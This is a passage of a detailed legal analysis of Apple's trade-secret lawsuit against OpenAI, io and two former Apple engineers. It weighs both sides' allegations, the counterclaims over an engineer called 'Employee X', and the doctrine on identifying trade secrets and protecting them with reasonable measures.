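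According to messages on Apple's laptops, OpenAI also told recruits that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and should tell OpenAI "asap" if Apple asked them to. Apple says OpenAI advised them not to reveal where they were going and explained how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple makes a departing employee leave immediately instead of letting them stay the usual two weeks. In June, for example, Apple quickly made its head of smart glasses leave after OpenAI hired him, Gurman reported.

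Apple infers that OpenAI wanted its recruits to have two more weeks of access to secrets. Employees can have more innocent reasons to avoid being walked out, such as wanting to finish a project or say goodbye to colleagues. They are also generally free not to tell their employer where they are going next.

Apple complains that OpenAI helped people stay for their last two weeks, but also that people leaving for OpenAI failed to give two weeks' notice. Both complaints could be true if different employees did different things, but then it's less clear that they were all following the same advice.

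Some employees allegedly emailed Apple's engineering data and manufacturing documents to their personal accounts around the time they left. Apple says they did this "at OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit". The "or" means the claim could cover an employee who took files to impress a new boss without being told to. On 3 August, Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

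Apple uses the advice on how to resign mainly to show what the defendants knew, since giving such advice isn't itself theft of a trade secret. The offboarding document refers to employees' duties under the IPA, Apple's confidentiality contract, so Apple argues that nobody who handed it out could claim not to know about those duties.

OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help new hires comply with Apple's security requirements, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI alleges in its countersuit that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*.

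### The February letter

Apple says that in its February letter it asked OpenAI to investigate and fix any problems and to discuss its precautions. According to Apple, OpenAI "never responded", so Apple had to investigate further and eventually sue.

The emails that OpenAI published in August show a more embarrassing sequence of events:

1. At 5:53 p.m. on 23 February, Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed OpenAI's general counsel. The subject line was about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. Gross referred to an attached letter and asked when they could discuss it.
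2. Thirteen minutes later, Gross emailed again to thank the general counsel for a phone call that had never happened.
3. That evening the general counsel wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers, accused Gross of lying, and asked whether he really represented Apple.
4. The next day Gross apologised. He explained that he had meant the second email for a former Apple employee, who had phoned him and offered to cooperate.
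5. On 25 February, one of Apple's in-house lawyers confirmed that Gross's firm represented Apple and told the general counsel to send any further questions to the firm.

OpenAI says it then heard nothing until the lawsuit. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Apple has since acknowledged that its outside lawyers emailed the wrong OpenAI employee.

Neither company describes this exchange very fairly. The general counsel replied to Apple within hours, but only about Gross's behaviour, so Apple's "never responded" is accurate only if it refers to the concerns in the letter. OpenAI writes as if Apple had simply contacted the wrong person, but in his apology Gross said only that the second email was a mistake, and he referred to the first as "my email and letter".

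OpenAI also claims that Apple told it they were "resolving any issues". In the email, Gross used those words about the former employee's offer to cooperate, not about Apple's concerns with OpenAI.

We can't be certain which letter the general counsel received. The published emails list only one letter as an attachment, and its file name suggests that it was addressed to the former employee. OpenAI didn't publish the letter, so we can't tell how specific Apple was. OpenAI says Apple never raised the allegations now in the lawsuit.

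The letter could matter because OpenAI's liability depends partly on what it knew or had reason to know. If the letter gave a clear warning on 23 February, OpenAI would find it harder to say it had no reason to suspect anything after that date. Liu's alleged downloads began two weeks earlier and continued for "several weeks", so some may have come after the warning. Apple's argument is weak if the letter was vague or the general counsel received the wrong one.

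### The six claims

Apple's six claims divide among the defendants as follows, with the two OpenAI entities sharing one:

| Claim | Against | Legal basis | What Apple wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liu | DTSA | Preliminary injunction |
| 2 | Tan | DTSA | Injunctions, damages and exemplary damages |
| 3 | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | DTSA | Injunctions, damages and exemplary damages |
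| 4 | io Products | DTSA | Injunctions, damages and exemplary damages |
| 5 | Liu | Breach of the IPA | Preliminary injunction |
| 6 | Tan | Breach of the IPA | Injunctions and damages |

Apple wants less from Liu because his employment contract contains an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause has an exception for preliminary injunctions, which Apple says it is relying on. So although Apple's most detailed evidence is against Liu, it isn't specifically asking the jury to make him pay damages. The October stipulation also gave Apple most of what it wanted from him in court, so a trial may have little left to decide about him unless Apple changes its claims.

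For each of its four DTSA claims, Apple has to prove that the particular defendant misappropriated trade secrets. Apple accuses OpenAI and io of nearly the same misconduct, including unauthorised access to Apple's systems, but Liu is the only person whose unauthorised access it describes in detail. He joined OpenAI in January 2026, months after io's team had merged into it. Apple's claim that the two companies are really one would help explain why io should answer for his conduct.

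The contract claims give Apple a fallback, because the IPA protects confidential information even if it isn't valuable enough to be a trade secret. They may also be easier to prove. If Liu kept a work laptop, he broke his promise to return Apple's property, whatever was on it. But only the employees signed the IPA, so if the court decides a file was confidential but not a trade secret, Apple could still pursue Tan or Liu over it, though none of its six claims would make OpenAI liable.

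### What Apple wants from the court

Apple doesn't put a figure on its losses and says it will prove the amount at trial. The DTSA allows it to recover its actual losses, plus any of the defendants' gains not already counted in those losses. Suppose the rival in the earlier example used the stolen oven temperatures and cost the bicycle maker $2 million in profits. If the rival also saved $3 million in research, the court could award $5 million, provided no money was counted twice. The court could instead order the rival to pay a reasonable royalty, roughly what an honest company would have paid for permission to use the information.

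Exemplary damages are extra money a court can award to punish a defendant. Under the DTSA they can be up to twice the ordinary damages, so the bicycle maker could receive as much as $15 million in total. They are available only if the misappropriation was both "willful" and "malicious". Apple alleges both against OpenAI and io, but in its claim against Tan it alleges only that he acted willfully. This looks like a drafting slip, since Apple uses both words in its final list of requests. Apple also wants interest and its lawyers' fees.

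Apple wants money, the return of its property, an order to preserve evidence, and a declaration that the defendants have no right to use its secrets. It also wants a permanent injunction forbidding them to possess, use or disclose those secrets, because it argues that the harm is continuing.

Apple now wants injunctions that would bar products built with the disputed information, according to Faisal. These could be the most expensive remedy for OpenAI. If a jury found that one of OpenAI's devices depended on an Apple secret, OpenAI might have to redesign the device to keep selling it.

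## OpenAI's case: its denial, its defences and its accusation against Apple

OpenAI denies Apple's allegations, and its denial became more definite over the summer. In July it told reporters it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" (Fortune, 2026). In its blog post of 3 August, it wrote, "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets".

Denying that it has Apple's secrets is much riskier for OpenAI than denying that it wants them, because a few old files on an engineer's laptop could make the first denial look false. In the injunction motion it filed the same day, Apple said several of its former employees at OpenAI had contacted it since July about returning Apple devices they had kept, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI couldn't yet be sure what its employees had, though it doesn't mean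 that OpenAI has Apple's secrets. By October OpenAI was telling the court it had "no need or desire" for the secrets, which is closer to what it said in July.

When xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used nearly the same words, writing that the company "does not need or want anyone's" trade secrets, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The phrase is probably OpenAI's standard reply rather than the result of an investigation into Apple's claims.

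OpenAI says it doesn't need Apple's secrets because it is "building something entirely new and different from anything at Apple". But most of the secrets Apple describes are about how to make and test devices. Even a doughnut-shaped speaker, which would be unlike anything Apple sells, would need a finish on its case, a power supply and a way to test its circuit boards. Apple argues that the harm grows every day as OpenAI works its knowledge of Apple's information into its hardware, 9to5Mac reported.

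### Liu and his former colleagues

OpenAI says Liu was helping Apple, not stealing from it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the motion to dismiss, in which OpenAI wrote that in many of the incidents Apple cites, former employees were "trying to help Apple, at Apple's request", so that their old teams could carry on without them.

OpenAI published some of Liu's messages with Apple employees in its August post, after blacking out technical details. In California time, they show the following:

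- 22 and 23 January: a colleague, apparently Liu's manager, copied his work files as he left. Liu suggested also copying the other files in his iCloud folder.
- 26 January: Liu said the colleague could stay signed in to his iCloud account to get files, but should sign out of iMessage because messages about his new job might appear on the laptop. That evening he answered a question about Apple's product plans.
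- 30 January: the colleague signed out of Liu's iCloud account and chose not to keep a copy of its contents.
- 13 February: Liu answered another technical question and suggested someone at Apple to ask.
- 5 March: Liu told several Apple employees which team folder held a power diagram. One of them called the conversation "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

These messages help Liu because they show that he was handing files over and that Apple employees kept asking him for help long after he had left. They also make Apple look rather casual about its secrets, since someone at Apple was discussing product plans with an OpenAI employee.

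However, the messages OpenAI published don't explain the downloads. Apple says that around 9 February Liu discovered he could still open its shared files, but OpenAI published no messages sent between 30 January and 13 February. Nobody asks him to download anything from Apple's network in the published messages. OpenAI accuses Apple of relying on "selectively excerpted communications", but OpenAI also chose which excerpts to publish.

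The defendants gave a fuller explanation in a brief on 26 August, which iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026) summarises. They said Liu made the downloads at the direction of Apple employees and for Apple's benefit, and that Apple employees also used his login to download documents. If that's true, some of the downloads Apple attributes to Liu may not be his. Apple should be able to check this, because server logs often record which device or network address a user connected from.

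The defendants also said that the recipient of Liu's message about still having access was an Apple employee, and that he sent it after a colleague had asked for help finding documents. According to Apple, the recipient was the colleague he later helped to get a job at OpenAI. Both descriptions fit her, since she still worked at Apple in February.

Apple answered in its brief of 19 August that "a manager's transition question is not authorization to raid Apple's confidential repository". It added that the defendants had cited nothing to suggest that anyone at Apple knew about or approved the downloads, according to KNTS in *Apple fires back at OpenAI's bid to dismiss its trade secret lawsuit*. Judging by the messages OpenAI published, Apple is right about this. To clear Liu, OpenAI probably needs a message from someone at Apple asking him for the files he downloaded.

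Liu has also submitted a partly redacted declaration to the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), it covers the alleged destruction of evidence and the use of Apple's files after he moved to OpenAI.

### The job interviews

OpenAI says Tan followed normal recruiting practice. In the August brief, the defendants said he asked candidates to bring "shipped" parts, which they called a common and harmless way for engineers to discuss their past work. If Tan's message specified shipped parts, this is a good answer to one of Apple's most striking allegations.

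This answer is weaker against the written instructions Apple quotes, which told candidates to bring prototypes and CAD material. Prototypes aren't shipped products, and CAD files can contain details that are hard to work out even from a phone already on sale, such as how much a part's dimensions may vary.

OpenAI attached its interview guide and a website listing Apple's code names to the motion, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). OpenAI presumably included the website to show that Tan could mention a code name without revealing a secret. That argument would hold for any name listed there before the interview, but it wouldn't explain why he allegedly asked a candidate about Apple's plan for an unannounced product.

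OpenAI's best argument about the interviews is that Apple has filled gaps in its evidence with assumptions, which is a weakness in Apple's case. "A request that a candidate bring 'parts' becomes assumed receipt of confidential information," the defendants wrote, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple's trade secret theft lawsuit tossed*. They also said Apple assumes that a candidate who downloaded files before an interview must have disclosed them during it.

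OpenAI had called its innocent explanation for Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible". Apple replied that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a case continues when both sides' explanations are plausible. That was a good answer to a motion to dismiss, but at trial Apple will have to show that its explanation is more likely than OpenAI's, and OpenAI would win if the two were equally likely.

### Apple's own systems

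OpenAI also blames Apple for the files that former employees still have. It says Apple encourages its staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work, which mixes their own files with the company's, according to Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026). It also says Apple often fails to cut off employees' access when they leave. OpenAI wrote in August that some former employees can therefore still reach Apple's files "despite not wanting them or even being aware of them".

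OpenAI opposed the injunction on 31 August, calling the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". It argued that Apple had failed to show that its former employees had stolen any confidential information, according to Charlton (2026), in *Dispute With OpenAI Said to Be a 'Mess of Apple's Own Making'*. OpenAI wrote that Apple "cannot use its own sloppy procedures to blame others for its own mess".

This seems a fair defence for an engineer whose home computer still has a copy of an old work folder. Liu's messages support it by showing that he kept Apple files in his iCloud account and that a colleague at Apple knew. It is less convincing for Liu himself, because his alleged "LOL" message suggests he knew that he still had access and that Apple hadn't intended it. It also doesn't cover people who emailed Apple's documents to themselves.

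Apple replies that the case concerns deliberate theft and is "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information", according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The companies also disagree about how often former employees keep their access. Apple blames a "rare authentication bug" for Liu's continued access, while OpenAI calls leftover access "a common issue". Apple's records of who logged in after leaving should show which description is more accurate.

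OpenAI goes further, arguing from the same facts that Apple protected its files too poorly for them to count as trade secrets. AppleInsider, which consulted an attorney, predicts in *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) that this argument "probably won't work out that well for OpenAI".

Liu and Tan also object to how Apple got its evidence. They say that some of their messages were personal and that Apple obtained them only through unauthorised access (Shultz, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*). The messages OpenAI published show that Liu's accounts were still signed in on a laptop at Apple several days after he left, which is one way this could have happened. Apple says it found the messages on work laptops.

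Even if Apple shouldn't have read the messages, that wouldn't change their contents. Federal judges don't automatically exclude evidence from a civil case because a private company obtained it improperly, although they can penalise the company. The objection may therefore be more useful to Liu as a complaint against Apple than as a defence.

### Engineers who want to leave

OpenAI says Apple is really suing because it is losing engineers. In its motion to dismiss, it called the case "baseless and pretextual" and accused Apple of trying to make up for its "shortcomings in the market for talent" and its failures in AI. Axios counted nearly 50 variations of the word "fail" in the 31-page document.

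In November OpenAI added that Apple's policies let it accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. OpenAI called this "a trap" that Apple can use whenever it wants to hold back a competitor.

OpenAI has a strong defence of the hiring itself. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California. But he added that if employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

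Asked about the motion, Apple repeated its July statement that it would "always defend our teams' hard work and innovations". It didn't respond to the point about talent. It has sued only two of the 400 or so people who left, which suggests it isn't campaigning against departures in general. But an Apple engineer considering a move to OpenAI may well hesitate after reading about Liu.

Apple's motive matters less than OpenAI suggests. A company can sue partly to frighten its employees and still be right that a rival took its secrets. Motive would matter more if OpenAI won, because the DTSA lets a court order a plaintiff that brought its claim in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees.

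### The motion to dismiss

OpenAI's central legal argument was that Apple had never connected a particular secret to the reason the law protects it and to the way a particular defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. The bicycle maker in the earlier example could do this easily. Its secret is the oven temperatures, which the law protects because they are valuable and the company kept them confidential, and the engineer copied them on her last evening.

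OpenAI said Apple had instead offered "vague categories and catch-alls" such as confidential testing data and supplier relationships. It also said Apple treated allegations about one person as proof that another had acquired or used a secret.

The defendants made three further objections in their August brief:

- Apple's story about the metal-finishing partner is an accusation of fraud, and Rule 9(b) requires a plaintiff to give the particulars of a fraud. That normally means who said what to whom, and when. Apple's complaint leaves most of this out, so this was one of OpenAI's better points.
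- Apple described its harm in boilerplate terms, and it waited months to sue after its lawyers' misdirected email in February. Apple says it spent that time investigating.
- If the federal claims failed, Davila should decline to hear the contract claims too. They fall under state law, and a federal court can hear them here only because they accompany federal ones. The defendants said Apple hadn't answered this point.

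They asked Davila to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which would have prevented Apple from bringing the same claims again. This was ambitious because judges usually let a plaintiff rewrite a complaint that lacks detail, and Apple could probably have supplied more about the partner.

Apple answered on 19 August that most of these factual disputes should wait until after discovery. It said the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Quintara* allowed it to wait until summary judgment or trial to prove exactly what its secrets were. It also pointed out that describing the secrets in detail in a public complaint would destroy them.

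Apple also objected to the text messages, interview guide and website that OpenAI had attached. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally looks only at the complaint. The motion was therefore a poor place for OpenAI's best material, Liu's messages, because Davila couldn't yet weigh evidence about what happened.

### The employee who went back to Apple

OpenAI's accusation against Apple concerns an engineer it calls "Employee X", who left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months. In its filing of 14 October, OpenAI alleged that he had sent over a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to his personal accounts.

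According to Bot Mutiny, which links to both companies' filings, OpenAI said the files included detailed images of the device, engineering and manufacturing data, and information about suppliers. Other files covered standards for cosmetic finishes and for coating and sealing parts. Employee X allegedly sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day at OpenAI.

OpenAI also said it understood that he had presented its product plans to Apple's senior leadership, including the vice president of operations in Asia. It alleged that Apple was now using the information in a "new push into AI-enabled products", and gave Apple's new smart home accessories as an example.

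Apple replied the same day with its own account of the previous week:

1. At 2 p.m. on Friday 9 October, OpenAI told Apple it had reason to believe that the employee had kept confidential information. Apple began investigating that afternoon.
2. On Monday 12 October, Apple told OpenAI it had been "unable to locate any OpenAI confidential information" and asked for details that would help it search further.
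3. OpenAI didn't reply, and filed its accusation on Wednesday without telling Apple first.

Apple said that it would keep working with OpenAI to investigate, but that the matter was unrelated to its lawsuit. It also said it has policies to stop new employees from using a former employer's information.

Neither side had proved much by then. Apple had found nothing, but it had searched for only a few days and could have missed something. OpenAI seems to have rushed to file before the hearing on Apple's injunction, which is a little awkward because it had complained in August that Apple hadn't raised its concerns before suing.

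The presentation is the most serious part of the allegation because Apple may not have known about any files Employee X emailed to himself. If he described OpenAI's unreleased device to a vice president, Apple would find it much harder to claim it had no reason to know where the information came from. But OpenAI says only that it "understands" this happened, and it hasn't publicly named a witness or produced the slides.

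The smart home example is the weakest part. Employee X left OpenAI in June, and the Apple product line was new in October. Consumer hardware usually takes more than a year to develop, so Apple had probably designed most of the line before he left OpenAI. He could still have influenced Apple's later products.

### The counterclaims

On 27 November OpenAI turned the accusation into counterclaims, which are claims that a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same case. It filed 12, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026). *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they include federal trade-secret theft, interference with contracts and unfair competition under California law.

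OpenAI now says Employee X took "dozens" of documents containing confidential and trade-secret information, rather than over a hundred files. It may have decided that only some of the files were worth suing over, or it may have counted differently. It also now says that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place". The timing doesn't show this, since he could just as easily have disliked the job and taken the files on his way out. OpenAI says Apple's lawyers have tried to delay handing over information about him.

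OpenAI's other main accusation is that Apple has been "coercing and threatening" suppliers that work for both companies. For example, OpenAI says Apple demanded that they identify which of their people work on OpenAI's projects. Apple could have a legitimate reason to ask, since it claims that OpenAI already tricked one partner into using a secret process. But the answers would also tell Apple roughly how large and how far along OpenAI's projects are.

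OpenAI also accuses Apple of monitoring departing employees through their personal devices and accounts, and of using "expansive employment restraints" to limit OpenAI's access to engineers. *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) quotes that phrase from Bloomberg's report.

In its reply to the counterclaims, Apple stressed that "OpenAI has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". That is misleading, because the order is the stipulation OpenAI agreed to in October.

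### How the accusation affects Apple's claims

OpenAI could win money or an injunction of its own on its accusation, but the accusation isn't a defence to Apple's claims. Suppose the rival bicycle maker used the stolen oven temperatures and owes the first maker $5 million. The rival then proves that the first maker stole its paint recipe, and a jury awards the rival $2 million. The court might subtract the $2 million from what the rival owes, but the rival would still owe $3 million and have to stop using the temperatures.

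A partial exception is the doctrine of unclean hands, which lets a judge refuse an injunction to a plaintiff that has itself behaved badly. The misconduct must be closely connected to the plaintiff's claim, which may be one reason Apple insists that Employee X is unrelated to its lawsuit. OpenAI could more plausibly make the connection through Liu's messages, because Apple relies on them as evidence and OpenAI says Apple had no right to read them.

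The counterclaims should also give OpenAI more access to Apple's documents. Apple would then face the kind of intrusive search it has been demanding of OpenAI, which could make it more eager to settle.

The allegations about Employee X also carry a risk for OpenAI. OpenAI says it discovered what the employee had done during a forensic investigation arising from Apple's lawsuit, so it apparently went about four months without noticing that over a hundred confidential files had gone to personal accounts. If Apple's failure to cut off Liu's access means that its files weren't properly protected, Apple can make the same argument about OpenAI's files.

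OpenAI also asks the court to make the kind of inference it objects to when Apple makes it. It writes that there is "no explanation" for Employee X's emails except that he meant to use the documents at Apple. Yet it says that Apple can't treat a candidate's downloads before an interview as proof that OpenAI received anything. The cases differ because Employee X allegedly went on to brief Apple's executives. Without evidence of that briefing, though, OpenAI, much like Apple, could show that files left the company but not that its rival used them.

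## Are the secrets defined well enough, and did Apple protect them?

Apple has to prove that it had trade secrets before a jury can decide whether anyone misused them. OpenAI argues that the alleged secrets aren't specific enough to protect, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls Apple's US trade secret case 'rotten to its core'* (2026), and that Apple guarded them too carelessly.

The first objection is a serious problem for Apple's broadest claims, but a much smaller one for the files Liu allegedly downloaded. The second looks weaker, although that depends heavily on how many former employees could still open Apple's files. Neither company has published a full count.

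### Why a plaintiff has to identify its secrets

Suppose the bicycle maker tells the court that its secret is "know-how about hardening frames". Some of that is in any metallurgy textbook, so the rival can't tell what it is supposed to have taken. If the maker instead lists the oven temperatures in its spreadsheet, the rival can check whether anyone has published them, or show that its own engineers reached the same figures first. A list also stops the maker from claiming whatever it later finds in the rival's files.

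Under the federal rule from the Ninth Circuit's *InteliClear, LLC v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), a plaintiff must describe its secret with "sufficient particularity" to separate it from what people in the trade already know. It can't rely on categories or "catchall" phrases. The court reasoned that defendants need something concrete to rebut, and that judges and jurors lack the expertise to pick the secret parts out of a complex system.

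InteliClear, which makes software for stockbrokers, accused a former customer of copying its database. It first described its secrets in general terms, such as the system's "unique design and concepts". Its general manager then named particular tables, columns and account-number structures in a sealed statement. The Ninth Circuit ruled that a jury could find this specific enough, and that InteliClear needed only one well-described secret for its case to proceed at that stage.

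A precise description of a trade secret shows a rival exactly which information is worth having. Courts usually seal these descriptions, and often let only the rival's outside lawyers read them. Apple therefore had a good reason to leave the details out of a public complaint, but not out of the list it gave OpenAI privately.

### When Apple has to do it

Under section 2019.210 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff with a state trade-secret claim must identify its secrets "with reasonable particularity" before starting discovery about them. Apple avoided this rule by suing only under the DTSA and for breach of contract. The law firm MBHB's *Apple v. OpenAI* (2026) mistakenly lists a claim under the California statute too. A lawyer quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Apple v OpenAI* called Apple's choice a "strategic decision" and suggested that Apple wanted to avoid having to be specific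 later.

Before 2025, the choice might not have helped. WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Secret Law Incorporates California's Particularity Requirement* (2020) interpreted *InteliClear* as requiring identification before discovery in DTSA cases as well. Judge William Alsup, who also sat in the Northern District of California, applied the state rule to a DTSA dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies. He ordered the plaintiff, Quintara, to list its secrets as precisely as patent claims. He found that only two of the eleven met that standard and struck the rest.

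The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025). It held that the DTSA, unlike the California statute, sets no particular time for identifying secrets. Whether a description is specific enough is a question of fact, which a court should usually leave for summary judgment or trial.

Apple cited *Quintara* in its answer to the motion to dismiss, as MacRumors reported, and it seems to be right about the timing. But the decision doesn't let Apple stay vague for long. A judge can still limit early discovery to identifying the secrets, or exclude details that a plaintiff should have supplied earlier. In *Imax v. Cinema Technologies* (1998), Imax lost because it still hadn't given the exact dimensions and tolerances it claimed as secrets after lengthy discovery. Apple would be wise to have a precise list before fact discovery ends in March.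 OpenAI will have to meet the same standard for the files it says Employee X took.

Apple has to identify its secrets earlier in the case because it asked for an injunction. Federal courts require DTSA plaintiffs to identify their secrets with enough particularity before they can get a preliminary injunction, according to a seminar paper from ALFA International (2026), a network of law firms. Davila's "highly likely" remark suggests he thought Apple could do this for at least some of its secrets.

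Apple had requested documents containing "Apple Originated Information". In his discovery order of 13 October, Davila called that term "amorphous as currently defined", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He told Apple to discuss the term with the defendants and, if it still wanted the documents, to return with a narrower definition within five days. The defendants had also complained that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files. Davila found this complaint "not entirely frivolous", but said it ignored the preliminary list of secrets Apple had already given them.

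Davila has ruled for Apple on this point before. In 2023, he found that Apple had "sufficiently identified" a trade secret in its suit against the chip startup Rivos, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Apple's chip trade-secrets suit against start-up can move forward, judge rules*. That ruling was only on a motion to dismiss, so Apple will have to show more at trial.

Apple's list has grown from 104 secrets to 481, but that doesn't make it more precise. In *InteliClear*, the Ninth Circuit quoted another court's remark that "it's not the volume, it's the particularity that matters". Apple would have to prove separately that each item is a secret, and no jury could sensibly consider 481 of them. In Waymo's suit against Uber, Alsup made Waymo cut a list of 121 alleged secrets to fewer than ten for trial. Davila will probably press Apple to make a similar cut, and Apple would presumably keep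 the items it can document best.

### Supply-chain know-how and a presentation on circuit boards

The secrets in Apple's complaint range from its knowledge of how to coordinate its suppliers, vendors and internal teams to the presentation about making and testing circuit boards that Liu allegedly downloaded.

| | Supply-chain know-how | Circuit-board presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Knowledge spread across many people and documents | One document with text, photographs and test data |
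| Checking whether it is already public | Hard, because its limits are unclear | Possible page by page |
| Proving that someone took it | Apple has to show what a person remembered and used | Apple says its server logs recorded the download |
| Obeying an order not to use it | A manager couldn't easily tell which decisions would break the order | OpenAI can search for the file and lock it away |

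The presentation is much easier to enforce, but Apple can't assume that every page is secret, since some may describe standard ways of testing circuit boards. In *InteliClear*, the Ninth Circuit discussed an earlier case that a software company lost after submitting 43 pages about its product without separating the secrets from everything else. Apple would do better to point to particular parts, such as the explanation of which machine can diagnose which fault. Apple will have more work to do with the compilation of over a thousand pages that Liu allegedly downloaded, because a plaintiff can't hand over a mass of documents without identifying the secrets in them.

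Apple's supply chain could support a trade-secret claim. A combination of known parts can be a secret, as InteliClear argued about its database, but the owner has to specify the parts and how they fit together. Quintara's vendor database was one of the two secrets that passed Alsup's strict test. Apple could similarly list the suppliers of a particular battery, each one's share of orders and the prices Apple pays.

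Apple probably can't protect Tan's general ability to manage suppliers. Apple itself won a California case on this point, *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), after hiring engineers from a startup. According to MBHB's summary, the court ruled that evidence that former employees drew on the knowledge and skills they had gained did not prove misappropriation. The ruling was under state law, but OpenAI can still cite it against Apple.

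Apple may also have to prove that some of the secrets belong to it and not to its suppliers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects OpenAI to argue that some of the information reflects what suppliers could do independently. That argument could matter for metal finishing, because the unnamed partner, which Apple says works with it on "experimentation", may have contributed ideas of its own. Apple's contracts with the partner should settle who owns the results, but they aren't public.

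### What Apple does to protect its information

To meet the DTSA's requirement of "reasonable measures", Apple relies on several kinds of precaution, which it describes at length in the complaint:

- **Contracts.** All employees sign the IPA, and each year they take a course that covers confidentiality.
- **Need-to-know access.** Only employees who are working on a project and have authorisation can open its files. Some badges work only in certain buildings, and employees must escort anyone without one.
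- **Exit procedures.** Departing employees must return their devices and badges. Apple reminds them of their duties and turns off their access to its network storage.
- **Supplier agreements.** Suppliers sign confidentiality contracts, guard their premises and keep track of confidential materials, including scrap. Apple also has its own process for shipping prototypes.

These procedures predate this lawsuit. *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al* (2023), Davila's order in the earlier Northern District of California case, describes Apple's account of the same kind of employee agreement. According to Apple, some hardware employees who handled highly sensitive information also had to sign a checklist when they left.

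Still, the exit procedures failed with Liu, who by Apple's account kept a work laptop and his access to Apple's shared files. Apple doesn't say in the complaint whether it tried to lock the laptop remotely or what else it did to recover it. This matters because Liu had worked on some of Apple's most sensitive products.

### Reasonable measures and perfect ones

A company can make mistakes and still have taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that a jury could find a printing-press maker's precautions reasonable even though it had let suppliers keep copies of confidential drawings. Judge Richard Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", since extreme precautions interfere with work.

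The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in *InteliClear*. InteliClear had encrypted its code and made its customers promise confidentiality. Its former customer produced screenshots showing parts of the system that users could see, but the court held that InteliClear's precautions were good enough to get it to trial.

In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals* (2019), by contrast, a federal judge in Illinois refused a preliminary injunction to a seller of grinding wheels whose former president had joined a competitor. The company hadn't made its employees sign confidentiality agreements, trained them to protect its information, or limited access to those who needed it. The judge concluded that the company was unlikely to prove it had any trade secrets.

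Apple is much closer to InteliClear than to the grinding-wheel company. One unreturned laptop doesn't make its whole system unreasonable, and neither does a software bug Apple didn't know about, especially if it fixed the bug as quickly as it says. Lowenstein Sandler points out that attempts to get around Apple's security could help show that people understood the information was confidential. Liu's alleged advice on copying files "to avoid trouble with the security team" is an obvious example.

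OpenAI's better argument is that Apple's ordinary practices let files leave the company. If Apple really does encourage employees to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts, those who resign will take some files with them even without a bug or dishonesty. Apple has made this argument easier for OpenAI by accusing at least 11 more former employees, which helps Apple show a pattern of theft but also suggests that its exit checks don't work very well.

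That evidence would have to be strong to defeat the whole case. It is more likely to defeat Apple's claims over particular items, because a jury could find that Apple adequately protected a restricted engineering folder but not the files it let employees copy to iCloud. The lawyer quoted by Cozen O'Connor said courts don't usually decide whether measures were reasonable at the pleading stage, so the court will probably leave this question for summary judgment or trial too.

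### What the employment contracts add

The IPA's wording determines how much it helps Apple with files that aren't trade secrets, and Apple quotes different passages for Liu and Tan.

Liu promised to return "all documents and materials of any kind pertaining to your work at Apple". That promise covers an ordinary work file on the laptop, even if nothing in it was confidential. It applies less clearly to the files he allegedly downloaded after he left, so Apple also relies on his promises not to use or disclose "Proprietary Information" and to follow its rules for protecting it.

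The passages quoted for Tan are all about "Proprietary Information", so the claim against him depends more on what that term means. Apple doesn't quote the definition in its complaint.

A broad definition could hurt Apple, because California courts won't enforce a confidentiality agreement that works as a ban on competing. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a state appeals court refused to enforce one so broad that it effectively barred a securities trader from working in his field. Apple therefore has a stronger argument when it uses the IPA to recover laptops and files than when it uses it to restrict Tan's use of what he remembers.

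Davila let a contract claim against five former Apple employees go ahead in the Rivos case, The Spokesman-Review reported, so he may well do the same here. Apple still needs at least one genuine trade secret for its case against OpenAI and io, which didn't sign the IPA.

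## Does the evidence reach OpenAI itself, or only individual employees?

To hold OpenAI liable, Apple has to prove that its files were trade secrets, that Liu took them, and that OpenAI's connection to what he did goes beyond employing him.

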